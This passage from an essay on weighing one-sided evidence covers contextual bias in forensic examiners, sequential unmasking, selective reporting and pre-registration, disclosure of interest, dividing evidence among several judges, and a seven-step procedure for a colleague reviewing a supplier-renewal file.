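Context can also make one piece of evidence look like several. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes research in which eyewitnesses who heard that a suspect had confessed often changed their identification to fit. If a fingerprint examiner also hears about the confession, a court may think it has three independent reasons to convict when the identification and the fingerprint finding partly repeat the confession. This is the shared-source error again, and it can happen without the witness or the examiner realising.

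*Linear sequential unmasking* controls the order in which an examiner learns things. *Biased and Biasing* explains that she starts with the evidence itself, such as the print from the crime scene, before she sees the suspect's print or hears any theory of what happened. She then gets the other information in order, beginning with what is most relevant and objective and least likely to bias her. The FBI adopted a more linear approach partly because it had mistakenly identified a man called Mayfield. Official investigators found that circular reasoning had played a role in that error.

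The same procedure would suit the colleague. He could read the delivery log first and write down his estimate of the chance that renewal is the right decision, say 40 per cent. If he says 70 per cent after reading the note about the strike, the earlier figure lets him and the manager see that the note raised his estimate by 30 points, and they can ask whether it deserves that much weight.

Context can still determine people's conclusions when they see it after the other evidence. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* reports a study in which participants decided the manner of death, such as suicide or homicide, in cases of a single gunshot wound. They relied more on the context than on the autopsy whichever came first, and changed their initial conclusions to fit the context. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because an autopsy may give little evidence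 of who fired the gun. But the benefit of sequencing may be that it leaves a record of people's initial conclusions, rather than that it changes their final verdict.

Some laboratories go further and never give examiners information they don't need for their task. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, people often object that context makes decisions more accurate. William Thompson replies in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* with a model in which an examiner declares a match when two prints are similar enough. Irrelevant context can lead her to accept less similarity, which can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

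In a hypothetical example, a strict examiner declares a match for 70 per cent of pairs of prints that come from the same finger and 0.1 per cent of pairs that don't, so a match multiplies the odds that the prints share a source by 700. After hearing about a confession, she relaxes her standard and declares a match for 80 per cent of same-finger pairs and 1 per cent of different-finger pairs. She misses fewer true matches, but each match now multiplies the odds by only 80. A court that doesn't know she has relaxed her standard will still multiply by 700, and will then count the confession as separate evidence.

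Stating a belief can strengthen it, as Hu and Simmons found, so a judge who records a verdict early may become attached to it. He can reduce that risk by writing a probability instead and noting what would change his mind. Whoever sets the order of the evidence also has some power over the result. If the manager classes the best delivery month as raw evidence and the complaints as context, she makes an order that flatters her look scientific.

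### Making the reporting rule public

The cheapest remedy for selection is to tell the judge how large the pool was. If a speaker who wants him to bet on heads names three heads, the right probability that the coin favours heads depends heavily on how many flips she saw:

| Flips she saw | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.50 |

Judges who know the size of the pool may still correct too little, as the students in the urn experiment did. An informed party can also define the pool to suit herself. The manager can truthfully say she had forty documents if she counts only emails and leaves out the warehouse's phone log.

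When studies are registered before they start, the judge knows how many results to expect. The register also records what each study set out to measure, so he can tell when a published article has replaced a failed outcome with a more successful one. Turner and colleagues found that newer antidepressant trials were reported more accurately than older ones, which suggests that registration helps. But a register works only if it includes every study and somebody compares its entries with the published articles.

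Registration may also give the informed party a new advantage, because it is a form of advance commitment. Such commitment helped the prosecutor win convictions. In the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, it led students who could withhold facts but not misreport them to reveal less. Judges who use a register should therefore ask whether the design was good as well as whether the researchers followed it.

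The judge learns much less from a declaration of interest than from a reporting rule. The declaration indicates which way the evidence probably leans, but not how far. Every speaker in the table could truthfully declare that she wants him to bet on heads, and he would still not know whether to say 0.89 or 0.50.

Declaring an interest could even make advice worse. Suppose a house is worth £200,000, and a valuer who profits from a high price would normally say £210,000. After declaring her interest, she may feel that the buyer has had fair warning and say £230,000. If he takes off £10,000 for bias, he values the house at £220,000, which is further from the truth than her usual £210,000. Declaring an interest could instead improve advice when the adviser has facts to show rather than an opinion, since the informed parties studied by Farina and Leccese disclosed more when they expected scepticism.

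### Giving judges different evidence

A manager with several judges can keep them from all making the same mistake by giving each one a different part of the file. Suppose a coin that favours heads is flipped nine times, and three judges vote on which side it favours. Each judge votes for the side that came up more often in the flips he saw.

| What each judge sees | Chance that the majority is right |
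|---|---|
| The same three flips | 74% |
| A different three flips | 83% |
| All nine flips | 86% |

Splitting the flips among the judges is much better than showing every judge the same three. But it is slightly worse than letting everyone see all nine, because a judge who saw three heads and a judge who saw two heads and a tail cast the same vote. The judges can make up the difference by reporting how many heads they saw instead of just voting.

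The person who divides the evidence can also rig the vote without hiding anything. Suppose the nine flips gave four heads and five tails. She gives two of the judges two heads and a tail each, and gives the third judge the remaining three tails. The vote is two to one for heads, although the judges together saw every flip and most were tails. Dividing the evidence at random makes this less likely, and adding up the judges' counts instead of their votes prevents it.

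Splitting the file works only if the judges give their opinions before they meet. Otherwise they may talk mainly about the information they all have, as the groups studied by Stasser and Titus did. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, accuracy was 63 per cent before people discussed the debate and 62 per cent afterwards. The manager should therefore collect each colleague's opinion in writing before anyone talks.

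### A procedure for a judge with one source

The colleague usually has only a folder from one person and an afternoon to read it, with no opposing advocate, register or fellow judges. He can still protect his judgement in several ways.

1. **Write down what would count against the conclusion.** He should do this before opening the folder. If he decides now that late deliveries would be a bad sign, he will find it harder to accept whichever explanation happens to fit the result, as judges do in Aina's model.

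2. **Read the plainest evidence first and record a probability.** He should leave the covering note until he has been through the delivery log, then record a new figure after reading it. The fingerprint examiners who changed their minds had no new information about the prints, and only their earlier answers revealed it.

3. **Ask how many items there were, how she chose them and why she stopped.** The answer can move the right probability from 0.89 to 0.50 in the coin example. He should also check that she hasn't answered a different question, a trick that worked on most sellers in the negotiation experiment by Rogers and colleagues.

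4. **Pick some of the missing items himself, at random.** Suppose the supplier is mediocre, with twenty favourable documents out of forty, and the manager has shown him the best twelve. If he picks three of the other twenty-eight, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will be unfavourable. If she insists on choosing what he sees, he should raise his standard, as the employer did when he let the worker pick her reference.

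5. **Make the case for the other side.** A single question about the missing arguments was enough to weaken the pull of one-sided evidence in the lawsuit experiments by Brenner and colleagues. He could also ask someone else for a single critique. That was enough to provide most of the benefit of debate for the AI judges studied by Elasky and colleagues, as long as they checked the critic's claims.

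6. **Allow for more than one reporting rule.** If the manager can't or won't say how she chose, he shouldn't assume that she was either impartial or ruthless. For the speaker who named three heads, keeping both possibilities open gave 0.64, not 0.89 or 0.59.

7. **Give her a probability and say what it rests on.** "About 65 per cent, from twelve documents that you chose" is more useful than "renew", and it leaves him freer to change his mind. He should also be wary of feeling certain. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75 per cent of the time, and they had heard both sides.
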